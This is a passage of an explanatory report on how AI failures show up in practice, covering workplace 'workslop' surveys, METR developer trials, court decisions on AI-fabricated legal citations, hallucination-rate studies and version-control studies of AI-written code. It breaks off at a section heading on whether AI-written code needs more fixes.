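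The survey has no comparable figure for poor work that people produced without AI. Office workers circulated padded reports long before chatbots, and some people who now paste in AI text would otherwise have written something with little substance themselves. The survey is therefore decent evidence that many workers have received AI-generated work they found useless, but much weaker evidence that AI increased the total amount of useless work.

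BetterUp also had a commercial interest in the findings. In its summary, it names team trust and a confident attitude to AI as the two things that prevent workslop, says that neither comes from a better AI tool, and ends by advertising its coaching platform. It states that trust reduces workslop by 61 percent. Stanford's involvement is some reassurance about the method, but a single survey can show only that people in trusting teams report less workslop, not that trust is the cause. People in such teams may be slower to call a colleague's work slop.

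Workers who felt in control of AI tools were half as likely to send low-quality AI work as those who did not. This correlation matters for measuring AI failures because, if it is even roughly right, the amount of workslop depends on users as well as on the model, and could fall after a training course with no change in the AI.

Jacobs lists typical faults, including documents that are too long, hard to read or missing critical context. Benchmarks are poorly suited to finding missing context because the question normally includes everything the model needs. An office worker who asks for a project update, however, may forget to mention that the client rejected the same plan in March, and the update could then be well written but useless to its recipient.

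### Later surveys and their sponsors

Workday (2026), which sells AI software for managing staff and finances, ran a larger survey through Hanover Research in November 2025. All 3,200 respondents used AI and worked full time at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. Half held leadership roles, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AI speeds up work but fails to deliver real business value*. AI saved one to seven hours a week for 85 percent of respondents, by their own account, but nearly 40 percent of the time saved went on correcting, rewriting and checking the output.

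At that rate, someone who saves five hours loses two to rework and still gains three. Workday also reports that only 14 percent of employees consistently get clear, positive net outcomes, but that group could exclude even a worker who comes out ahead four weeks in five.

The 40 percent can't be used as an error rate either, because it includes time spent checking work that turns out to be sound. Among daily users, 77 percent review AI-generated work at least as carefully as work by people. In its release, Workday blames "generic" and "one-size-fits-all" tools for the problem and presents its own products as the alternative.

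A year after the BetterUp survey, Walla's *ה-AI חסך לכם זמן?* (2026), an article on an Israeli news site, reported an international study in which about 66 percent of workers had spent extra time checking colleagues' faulty AI output. This does not show a rise from BetterUp's 40 percent, because BetterUp surveyed only Americans and asked whether they had received workslop within a single month.

Software developers have answered such questions for longer. Atlassian, which sells software for organising development work, found in 2025 that 68 percent of developers saved more than ten hours a week with AI. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share dropped to 26 percent in Atlassian's next survey, and that engineering leaders spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do. AI models improved greatly in that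 year, so the tools probably didn't become that much less useful. Developers may have stopped comparing their week with one before AI, or they may have overestimated their savings in 2025. Atlassian (2025) also notes that developers spend only 16 percent of their time coding, or about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week, so a ten-hour saving would have to come largely from other tasks.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. It has an interest in the results because it sells verified technical knowledge to companies that build or use AI. Reports of its 2025 results disagree about the most relevant figures. In Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), 45 percent of developers name answers that are "almost right, but not quite" as a frustration, and 66 percent spend more time fixing such code. The Decoder's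 *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* gives 66 percent for almost-right answers and 45 percent for time-consuming debugging. The Decoder's version is more plausible because both articles call almost-right answers the main frustration, which should therefore have the higher percentage.

Stack Overflow changed the answer options on trust in AI for its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), which had 30,903 responses. With the new options, 87 percent of developers had some trust in AI output, up from 31 percent a year earlier. The 87 percent includes the 48 percent who trust AI when they can easily verify the output and another 16 percent who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Only 7 percent trust it for many tasks including important decisions. A developer who thinks AI code is often almost right, and always checks it, could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting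 in 2026 without any change of opinion.

Developers also seem to use AI for work in which they can spot its errors. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) shows that 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to generate code in areas they know well, while only 20 percent use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. They therefore probably catch a larger share of AI errors than an office worker who asks for a summary of an unfamiliar contract.

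### Why people pass on work they haven't checked

Checking is tedious and has no obvious end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, calls this a "verification burden". *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) relays the argument that a person writing a document knows roughly when it is done, while a person checking one doesn't know whether it contains an error or where the error might be. Wilkins concludes that errors are erasing the productivity gains altogether, a stronger claim than Workday's respondents made.

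AI has also made weak work harder to spot. In an article for the University of Hong Kong, Fahn and Li point out that length, polish and coherence used to be imperfect but useful signs of effort. A manager could glance at a sloppy memo and send it back. Now weak and strong drafts look alike, so the recipient has to read closely to tell them apart.

Many workers evidently don't check AI-generated content. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that the main reason they neglected to do so was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. This makes rework surveys harder to use as a measure of failure, because people spend no time correcting errors they don't look for. The most careless workplace could report the least rework, and a firm that starts checking properly would appear to get worse.

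Managers can make this worse by demanding AI use for its own sake. In BetterUp's survey, 41 percent of employees said their leaders had encouraged AI without explaining how or why to use it. In a memo reported by Fortune (2025), Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told teams to show that AI could not do a job before asking to hire anyone. In September 2026 he complained about "slop grenades", unreviewed AI output passed to coworkers (Southern, 2026, *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*). An executive so committed to AI has little reason to invent the problem, but one complaint doesn't show how common it is.

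The same pressure distorts what workers tell their employers. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. A survey that promises anonymity may get franker answers, but respondents can still be mistaken.

### Estimated time and measured time

METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities of AI systems, has tested how wrong such estimates can be. In a trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and the developers recorded how long it took. Because assignment was random, the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard, so the difference in average time is a fair estimate of AI's effect. The recorded times should also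 include corrections the developers made before finishing, but not later repairs by other people.

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. On average, the developers thought AI had made them roughly 20 percent faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points. This gap between belief and measurement is more useful here than the slowdown itself, which may not have applied to other programmers even at the time, because there were only 16 developers and they knew their projects well.

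The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

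Both of the newer estimates point to a speedup, but both intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, finds a speedup of 6 percent across the whole sample. The speedup was 12 percent for tasks that developers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI, so the developers had some idea of where AI would help.

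METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. The people and tasks that AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be left out. The models released during 2026 also came too late for the trial.

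Self-reports remain far more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise skip. A researcher may build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

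These participants were not the ones in the trials, and only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the gap between 67 percent and the measured results is only a rough estimate of error. It is still a reason to treat Workday's figures with caution. If an employee reports saving five hours and losing two to rework, but actually saves only two hours before rework, the net saving is zero.

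BetterUp's estimate of 20 minutes is even less reliable. Recipients compared the roughly 111 minutes they spent with the 91 or so they imagined they would otherwise have spent, a difference of 22 percent. METR's developers were off by 40 percentage points about tasks they had just done themselves. An error that large could eliminate the 20 minutes or triple it. Its direction is hard to guess, because the developers were judging a tool they had used, whereas the recipients were judging a colleague who had annoyed them. An employer could measure the extra time by giving staff comparable reports, some written with AI and some without, and timing how long each takes to correct, without telling staff which are which.

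## Court decisions on AI-fabricated citations

Courts keep better records of AI errors than offices do. A lawsuit gives one side a reason to look for mistakes in the other side's brief, the judge has to rule on the arguments, and many rulings are public. No opposing party looks for mistakes in a colleague's report or invented references in a scientific paper. Legal citations are also unusually easy to check, because the reader can use them to find the decision.

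The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers did their research with ChatGPT and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

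Castel's ruling then led to errors in legal databases that publishers had to fix. He attached one of the invented opinions as an example, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial databases of US law, both imported the fake opinion's text, including links to other fake cases. Within days, the publishers replaced the text with an image that nobody could search or link to.

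### What the database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions on AI-fabricated citations in April 2025. His list had reached 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds them through referrals and targeted searches, and uses software to extract and tag the details.

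Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds, or implies, that somebody relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough. As exceptions, he also includes some decisions in which the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI, and describes these as a judgement call.

The database counts court decisions, not faulty filings, so a brief with twenty invented cases can produce a single entry. A brief produces no entry if nobody notices the invented cases, and probably none if the parties settle before the judge writes anything. An entry also doesn't mean that the court punished anyone. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's database in October 2026 and found 587 US entries involving lawyers, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Others recorded a warning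 or an order to explain.

Of the 1,492 US entries in the database's October file, 885 (59 percent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 percent) involved lawyers. The rest mainly involved experts, judges and prosecutors. The lawyers tend to work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 US lawyer cases from before October 2025 and found that 90 percent of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Large firms may use AI just as much but have staff who check citations before filing, in which case their repairs leave no public record.

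Charlotin also records the type of error. The *Mata* entry lists ten instances of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, where a source does not say what the brief claims. Fabrication is the most common type, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), but misrepresentation is not much less common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters listed in October, or 42 percent, included a real authority cited for something it does not support. One entry can contain several types of error.

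Charlotin acknowledges that his list is incomplete. In early June 2026 it had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had attached a warning about unverifiable citations to 889 decisions and Westlaw to 797, according to UNC Law Library. The overlap between such lists can be used to estimate how many cases all of them miss. About 720 of Charlotin's US cases came from federal courts and 340 from state courts. But according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026), state courts handle the vast majority of American civil cases, about twenty million a year, and about three-quarters of those involve somebody without a lawyer. Fake citations are unlikely to be twice as common in federal court. State judges probably deal with many of them orally or in rulings that searches don't find.

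### Unknown tools and uncertain authors

Of the 587 US lawyer entries, 321 list the AI tool as "implied" and 145 as "unidentified", together 79 percent. Only 117 entries (20 percent) name a tool, and about half of those name ChatGPT or a GPT model. Pfefferkorn found a named tool in 30 percent of the cases a year earlier, so the information is getting scarcer.

Without knowing which tool was used, nobody can compare the error rates of different products, even if a developer discloses how many briefs its customers write. ChatGPT's lead among the named tools may reflect only its popularity. Even an entry that names ChatGPT usually doesn't identify the model, because OpenAI has changed the model behind that name many times. Researchers therefore cannot match court decisions to a particular model's benchmark scores, or use the decisions to test directly whether newer models cause fewer problems.

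"Implied" can also mean that the court was guessing about AI use. In one of the earliest entries, from Western Australia in May 2023, the judges wrote that a self-represented man may have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. The authorities he cited were fictitious, but nobody established where they came from.

*State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, is even harder to classify. The court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer admitted that they did not exist and that she had not checked enough. She said nobody had used generative AI to write that section, but could not explain how the cases got there. The court struck the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but did not decide where the citations came from. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026)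 found that a commercial tracker of AI incidents had listed the case anyway and recorded generative AI as the system responsible, although the tracker's published rules exclude judgments that leave the origin undecided.

The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI was absent, since she might have copied the passage from someone who had used it. But invented citations did exist before chatbots. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) mentions one in a federal case in Puerto Rico in 2009, and describes such inventions as rare at the time. Ordinary misreadings seem to have been more common. Liu and colleagues ran an automated checker on briefs that lawyers had submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use, and found several citation errors. An invented case is therefore fairly good evidence of AI, and much stronger evidence than a misrepresented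 one.

### Did the problem shrink in 2026?

Charlotin logged 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. The last figure covers only 54 of the quarter's 92 days. At the same pace, the full quarter would reach about 200, which would still be a steep fall unless many recent decisions have yet to be added to the database.

Past totals give an idea of how many that might be. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so the other 944 of the 2,334 decisions date from before 2026. But the database contained only about 712 decisions around the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, so about a quarter of the 944 were still missing then.

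The same method works for later dates. If courts issued the second quarter's 435 decisions at an even pace, they had issued 65/91 of them by 4 June. On that day the database listed 1,545 cases, as *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) recorded. The number missing was then

$$944 + 462 + 435 \times \tfrac{65}{91} - 1{,}545 \approx 172$$

In spring the database was about 170 decisions behind the courts, or five weeks' worth. On 17 May, when Charlotin's page showed 1,455 cases, the estimated gap was about 176.

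At the first quarter's pace, courts would have issued about 750 decisions between 1 July and 23 November, but the database has 493. If the database was again 170 decisions behind in late November, that backlog would explain two-thirds of the gap and leave a real fall of about 12 percent.

The rate at which Charlotin adds cases is a second test. It is based on when he found each case, so delays in finding them do not make recent weeks look low.

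| Date in 2026 | Cases in the database | Added per week since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | 1,455 | – |
| 4 June | 1,545 | 35 |
| 10 October | 2,184 | 35 |
| 23 November | 2,334 | 24 |

Additions to the database held steady until October and then dropped by about a third. The drop could reflect a real decline in the autumn, but the researcher may also have been busy, or readers may have sent fewer tips. If Robert took the total from the database a week before her article appeared, the last rate would be 28 rather than 24.

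New cases involving lawyers had not slowed by early October. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 256 US lawyer entries for 2026 on 27 July, or 8.6 a week. Vaquill counted 361 by 10 October, which is 105 more, or 9.8 a week. Some of the entries added after 27 July will be decisions from before July. The two counts for 2025 are almost identical, at 208 and 207, which suggests the database is nearly complete for decisions more than about seven months old.

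In Britain, a separate list kept by a barrister was growing quickly. Lee's *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and by 28 October he had written *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). Lee includes suspected and disputed cases as well as confirmed ones, and some of the 24 new entries may be older decisions he had only just found. The increase therefore does not contradict Charlotin's quarterly figures, but it is a reason to doubt that the problem collapsed everywhere.

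The evidence suggests a modest fall by the third quarter, and the fourth is too recent to judge. Anyone who saved Charlotin's file in late August could settle much of this by comparing its second-quarter figures with the third-quarter figures from late November. Both sets would date from about eight weeks after the quarter ended, so they would be about equally incomplete.

Even a clear fall in the number of decisions would reflect the AI in use some months earlier, because courts take time to rule. In one Delaware case, the court had the faulty brief in January 2026 and imposed the sanction in November.

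### Are the models better?

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that hallucination is mostly a technical issue that developers can partly fix. Laboratory tests support his view over the long run. Lou and Shin report that in 2024 Dahl and colleagues asked language models questions about federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2. In 2025 Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering, which some vendors had marketed as free of hallucinations. According to Demir, the tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries.

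In those tests, models answered legal questions, whereas the courts' problem is with drafted documents. Liu and colleagues came closer to that problem by giving 92 drafting prompts, modelled on filings that had got people into trouble, to eight models that had successively been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up every one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name and its reference belonged to different cases.

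About 25 percent of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models failed this test. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release, from 2024, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.001). Newer models also put more citations in each document and cite lesser-known cases, which take longer to check.

Small rates per citation become large ones per brief. If a brief has ten citations and each is fake with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one fake is

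$$1 - (1 - r)^{10}$$

That is 94 percent at the GPT-3.5 rate, 12 percent at the best GPT-4o rate and 49 percent at the GPT-5.1 rate. In practice, errors probably cluster in some briefs, which would lower these figures. Even so, a lawyer who trusted the free ChatGPT of late 2025 was taking a serious risk.

The experiment ends with GPT-5.1, but by the second half of 2026 people were using models several releases newer. These models may well explain part of the fall in court cases. However, Liu and colleagues found that a newer model does not automatically cite better, so somebody would need to run the 92 prompts on the newer models before crediting them with the decline.

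The count of decisions should also be compared with the amount of AI-assisted text reaching the courts, which appears to be growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a Stanford study of complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four county courts. More than a third of the Santa Clara complaints examined from 2026 showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022. According to a study by MIT and the University of Southern California, described in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution*, federal lawsuits filed without a lawyer nearly doubled after ChatGPT became popular, and one complaint in five contained AI text.

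If AI use rose while hallucination cases held steady or fell, the failure rate per AI-assisted filing fell faster than the number of cases. But neither study can establish exactly how many filings used AI. The Stanford team found that a detector could flag from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* criticises the other study's detection method because such software disproportionately flags writing by non-native English speakers and misses paraphrased AI text. Complaints are also an imperfect guide to briefs, since they mostly set out facts and cite few cases.

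### Other reasons for a fall

More people may be checking citations before they file. A lawyer can now paste a citation into a free search page and immediately see whether the case exists. Courts are also demanding these checks. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Removing an invented case before filing is also a repair, but the database doesn't record it.

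Judges may also be tiring of the subject. In 2023 an invented case was newsworthy and deserved an opinion. By 2026 a busy judge could disregard the citation and deal with it in a footnote, which might count as a passing reference and so fall outside Charlotin's rules. Langham's figures are consistent with this. In 2025, 97 of 524 US decisions (19 percent) imposed a monetary sanction and 59 (11 percent) led to a disciplinary referral. In 2026, up to late July, 58 of 668 decisions (9 percent) imposed a monetary sanction and 21 (3 percent) led to a referral. On these numbers a case became less likely to end in a penalty, although Langham describes a crackdown. Part of the drop will be due to delay, since judges often order an explanation first and decide on punishment months later.

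The most worrying possibility is that the errors have changed and courts now miss them. Robert links the decline to a *Texas Lawyer* report of 16 November 2026, which suggested that subtler errors may be replacing fake citations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit had already said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law.

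A clerk can detect an invented case in seconds because a search for it finds nothing. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real but misrepresented case passes a standard citation check and may even concern a related area of law. To catch the error, someone has to read the opinion and compare it with the brief. If an AI model stopped inventing cases and started misdescribing real ones equally often, the number of faulty briefs would not change, but fewer of them would reach the database.

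Charlotin's database could test this because it records error types and dates. If misrepresentation's share of cases rises from quarter to quarter, substitution becomes more plausible. A steady share would not rule it out, since the database contains only the misrepresentations that somebody caught.

### Known risk or escaped failure

Fabricated citations hardly count as an escaped failure any more. The *Mata* case made legal hallucination famous in 2023, and Dahl and colleagues had measured it by 2024, yet lawyers kept filing invented cases. UNC Law Library likewise argues that the court cases reveal no unknown failure in AI or lawyers: "we know the risks, and these are them." The lawyers failed to check the work, as when nobody proofreads a misspelled menu. Better tests of the model would not have helped much, although better-informed users might have. Pfefferkorn notes that in many of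 her 114 cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong, and she partly blames vendors for overselling them.

Misrepresentation is a better candidate for an escaped failure, and Demir's experiment shows how a respected benchmark can miss it. In CaseHOLD, a test built from US court opinions, the model reads a passage in which a judge cites an earlier case, then chooses which of five holdings (statements of what the earlier court decided) belongs there. The right holding is always on the list, but when a lawyer does research, there may be no case that supports the argument.

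Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions replaced the correct holding with a similar one from a different case. The best of the six generative models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 88.2 percent on the original test but chose a wrong holding 37.8 percent of the time when the right answer was missing. The worst, the old GPT-4o-mini, did so 85.6 percent of the time. These were mostly small, cheap models running with little or no reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Either way, the original benchmark gives models no credit for recognising that nothing fits.

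A cautious model can also reject correct holdings. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, chose a wrong holding in only 30.1 percent of the altered questions. But it also answered "none" in 26.2 percent of the questions that did have a correct holding, compared with less than 8 percent for every generative model. A lawyer who gets an unnecessary "none" has to search again, while one who relies on a wrong holding may have to explain it to a judge at a hearing.

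Lou and Shin report that every legal benchmark they know of gives the model facts that a legal expert has already selected and ordered. Someone fighting an eviction without a lawyer will probably give a chatbot a long, angry story, leave out the date that matters, and include a mistaken belief about the law. When Lou and Shin introduced flaws typical of such users into a sample of questions from LEXam, a law exam benchmark, three models performed worse. The experiment was small and used multiple-choice questions, so it does not measure how many more fake citations these users get. But people without lawyers account for about 60 percent of the US cases in Charlotin's database, and existing benchmarks hardly test the conditions under which they use AI.

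### How big is the problem?

Charlotin, who knows the cases well, thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered", and a few hundred decisions a quarter worldwide are indeed few compared with twenty million state civil cases a year. But in April 2026 he told Michigan Public (*Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026) that the rate was still rising. He attributed the problem to AI that is "just too good — but not perfect", which presumably leads people to stop checking.

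Others who work with the same data disagree. Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that the problem was "metastasizing" and that courts would have to treat it as a core problem. Liu and colleagues call it systemic and quote judges who describe an "enormous waste of judicial resources". When Lee began writing about the subject in February 2025, he knew of two or three British cases and expected technology to have largely solved the problem by now, but he writes that he was wrong.

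Charlotin and the judges are partly talking about different quantities. Charlotin is comparing known cases with all litigation, and on that measure he is right. The judges are thinking of the hours each case takes, which can be many even if the cases are few. Neither knows how many invented or misused authorities went unnoticed. The number of invented ones may be modest where a competent opponent reads the brief, since it is easy to check whether an authority exists. The number could be much larger for misrepresented authorities, and in courts where neither side has a lawyer.

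### Who repairs a brief, and who pays

The opponent's lawyers often find the fake citations. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the lender's counsel discovered that six cited cases did not exist. The borrower's later papers brought the total to 23 fake citations. The lender was paying its lawyers for the time they spent looking for these cases.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how a repair can leave the original errors in place. In January 2026 the defendants told the judge that the plaintiffs' brief misquoted real cases and attributed made-up legal rules to them. A day later the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that he had removed the quotation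 marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The defendants had to write to the court again.

The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and it had trained more than 200 employees. A junior lawyer and a paralegal had checked the citations. All the cited cases were real, so checking that they existed would not have revealed a problem. The court did not sanction the firm but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

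That money went to the court, so it did not reimburse the defendants for finding the errors twice. Awards of legal fees do compensate the other side, and they produce the largest sums. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, Vaquill puts the total at $110,204.38, the highest figure for any US lawyer in the October file. Michigan Public reported $109,700 in sanctions and costs for what is probably the same case. The lawyers in *Couvrette* had also deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law, which the court called a coverup.

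Most cases cost far less. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries record a payment of more than a dollar, and the median of those payments, which include both fines and fee awards, is 3,000 dollars. At an illustrative rate of 400 dollars an hour, that would cover seven and a half hours of an opposing lawyer's time, if the opponent received it. In the other 73 percent of entries, the opponent and the taxpayer apparently bore the cost of the repair. The payments are therefore a poor measure of what the errors cost, and they depend partly on how the lawyer behaved afterwards. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases and found that lawyers who promptly admitted the error faced serious consequences much less often.

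Businesses and charities now offer tools that do some of this checking. Charlotin sells one, PelAIkan, which is free for three documents a month. He would gain from alarm about fake citations, which makes his view that the problem is small somewhat more credible. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free lookup against more than 18 million citations. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the lookup shows whether a case exists, but not whether the case supports the argument.

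Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* notes that checking quotations and legal claims requires the text of the opinion. People without a subscription to a commercial database may be unable to get it. AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. The model caught 84.4 percent of the errors overall and 83.2 percent of the misrepresentations, but only 52.8 percent of the wrong page references.

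It also raised many false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of warnings that were correct (precision), was 55.0 percent. If both figures pool all the citations, precision was

$$\frac{0.550 \times 0.844}{2 \times 0.844 - 0.550} \approx 0.41$$

About six in ten warnings flagged citations that had nothing wrong with them. About a quarter of the citations in the test set had errors, which is unusually high. A careful lawyer's brief would have fewer, so nearly all the warnings could be false, and the lawyer would still have to open each flagged case to find out.

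## Records of AI-written code after it is accepted

Software projects store their code in version control, which saves every change with its date and the account that made it. A researcher can take a line of code that an AI wrote in May and find out who changed it in June. These histories include repairs whether or not anyone objected to the original code, whereas a court record of a bad citation begins when somebody objects. No other record shows repair as closely while it happens, although most of the histories that researchers can read come from public, open-source projects.

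### How a code history records repairs

Programmers save their work in commits, each a set of changes with a short message such as "fix login error". A contributor usually adds commits to a shared project by opening a pull request, which others can review before somebody merges it into the main code. A revert is a later commit that undoes an earlier one. Churn is the share of new lines rewritten or deleted within a set time, often two weeks.

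Suppose an AI adds 200 lines to a shop's checkout page. A week later a programmer rewrites 20 of them because the shop now ships to Canada, and another 10 because the total was wrong. Churn is 15 percent, but only a third of it is repair. So researchers also sort later changes by purpose, usually based on the commit messages, and call fixing faults "corrective maintenance."

Researchers also have to decide which code AI wrote. Coding agents such as Codex, Copilot and Devin often leave traces, including a bot account, a typical branch name or a line in the commit message naming the AI as co-author. AIDev, a public dataset that several of the studies below use, collects pull requests with such traces. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit of 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents. The agent had made substantive changes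 in 88.9 percent of them, and 6.2 percent were human work. AI code mislabeled as human is harder to catch, because a programmer who pastes a chatbot's answer into a commit leaves no trace. The "human" code in these studies therefore contains an unknown amount of AI code, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

### What happens to a project that adopts AI

A simple comparison of projects before and after they adopt an AI tool would be misleading, because growing projects may be more likely to adopt one. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, dealt with this by building a comparison group. They found 806 GitHub projects that had added a settings file for Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, between January 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 projects that never added one but used the same programming language and had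 a similar history of activity. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among the adopters:

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

If warnings rose from 100 to 150 among adopters and from 100 to 120 in the comparison group, the estimated effect of Cursor would be 30 additional warnings. This assumes that warnings would have changed by the same amount in both groups without Cursor. Nobody can test that directly, but the groups' trends before adoption did not differ significantly.

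In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu applied the same method to agents that write whole pull requests. They split the projects into 401 that showed no sign of having used an AI editor before and 117 that had already used one, and matched each group with its own comparison projects.

| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
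|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | No clear change (+3%) | +36% | No clear change (+3%) |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | No clear change (−6%) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | No clear change (+19%) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

The warnings come from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely bugs, security problems and poor structure. Its complexity score estimates how hard the code is to follow, so it rises when conditions are nested inside other conditions. Neither the warnings nor the score is a count of failures, and some warnings are false alarms.

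The warning and complexity figures are also totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as a project grows. When He and colleagues accounted for the amount of code, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9 percent. Most of the deterioration in the table therefore seems to come from having more code, although the remaining 9 percent suggests the AI also wrote somewhat more convoluted code.

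The extra speed from Cursor faded after two months. One possible reason is that complicated code is slower to extend, and the study estimates how much slower. Its coefficient of −0.718 means that when complexity doubles, the lines added in the following month fall by

$$1 - 2^{-0.718} \approx 39\%$$

The paper's text gives the fall as 64.5 percent, but that figure is 2^0.718 − 1, the increase needed to recover from the fall. Calculated correctly, the 42 percent rise in complexity would reduce new code by about 22 percent, far too little to cancel the early gains. He et al. also doubt that complexity explains everything, and suspect that many developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

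In projects that had already used an AI editor, code complexity was significantly higher than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the increase.

The outcome also seems to vary with how a team sets up its tools. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used the same agent data to check which projects stored instructions for the AI alongside their code, such as naming rules or a description of the design. Among projects that had not previously used an AI editor, complexity rose 53 percent in those without such files and 27 percent in those with them. The files may not have caused this difference, since teams that write instructions may be more careful in general.

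### Does AI-written code need more fixes?

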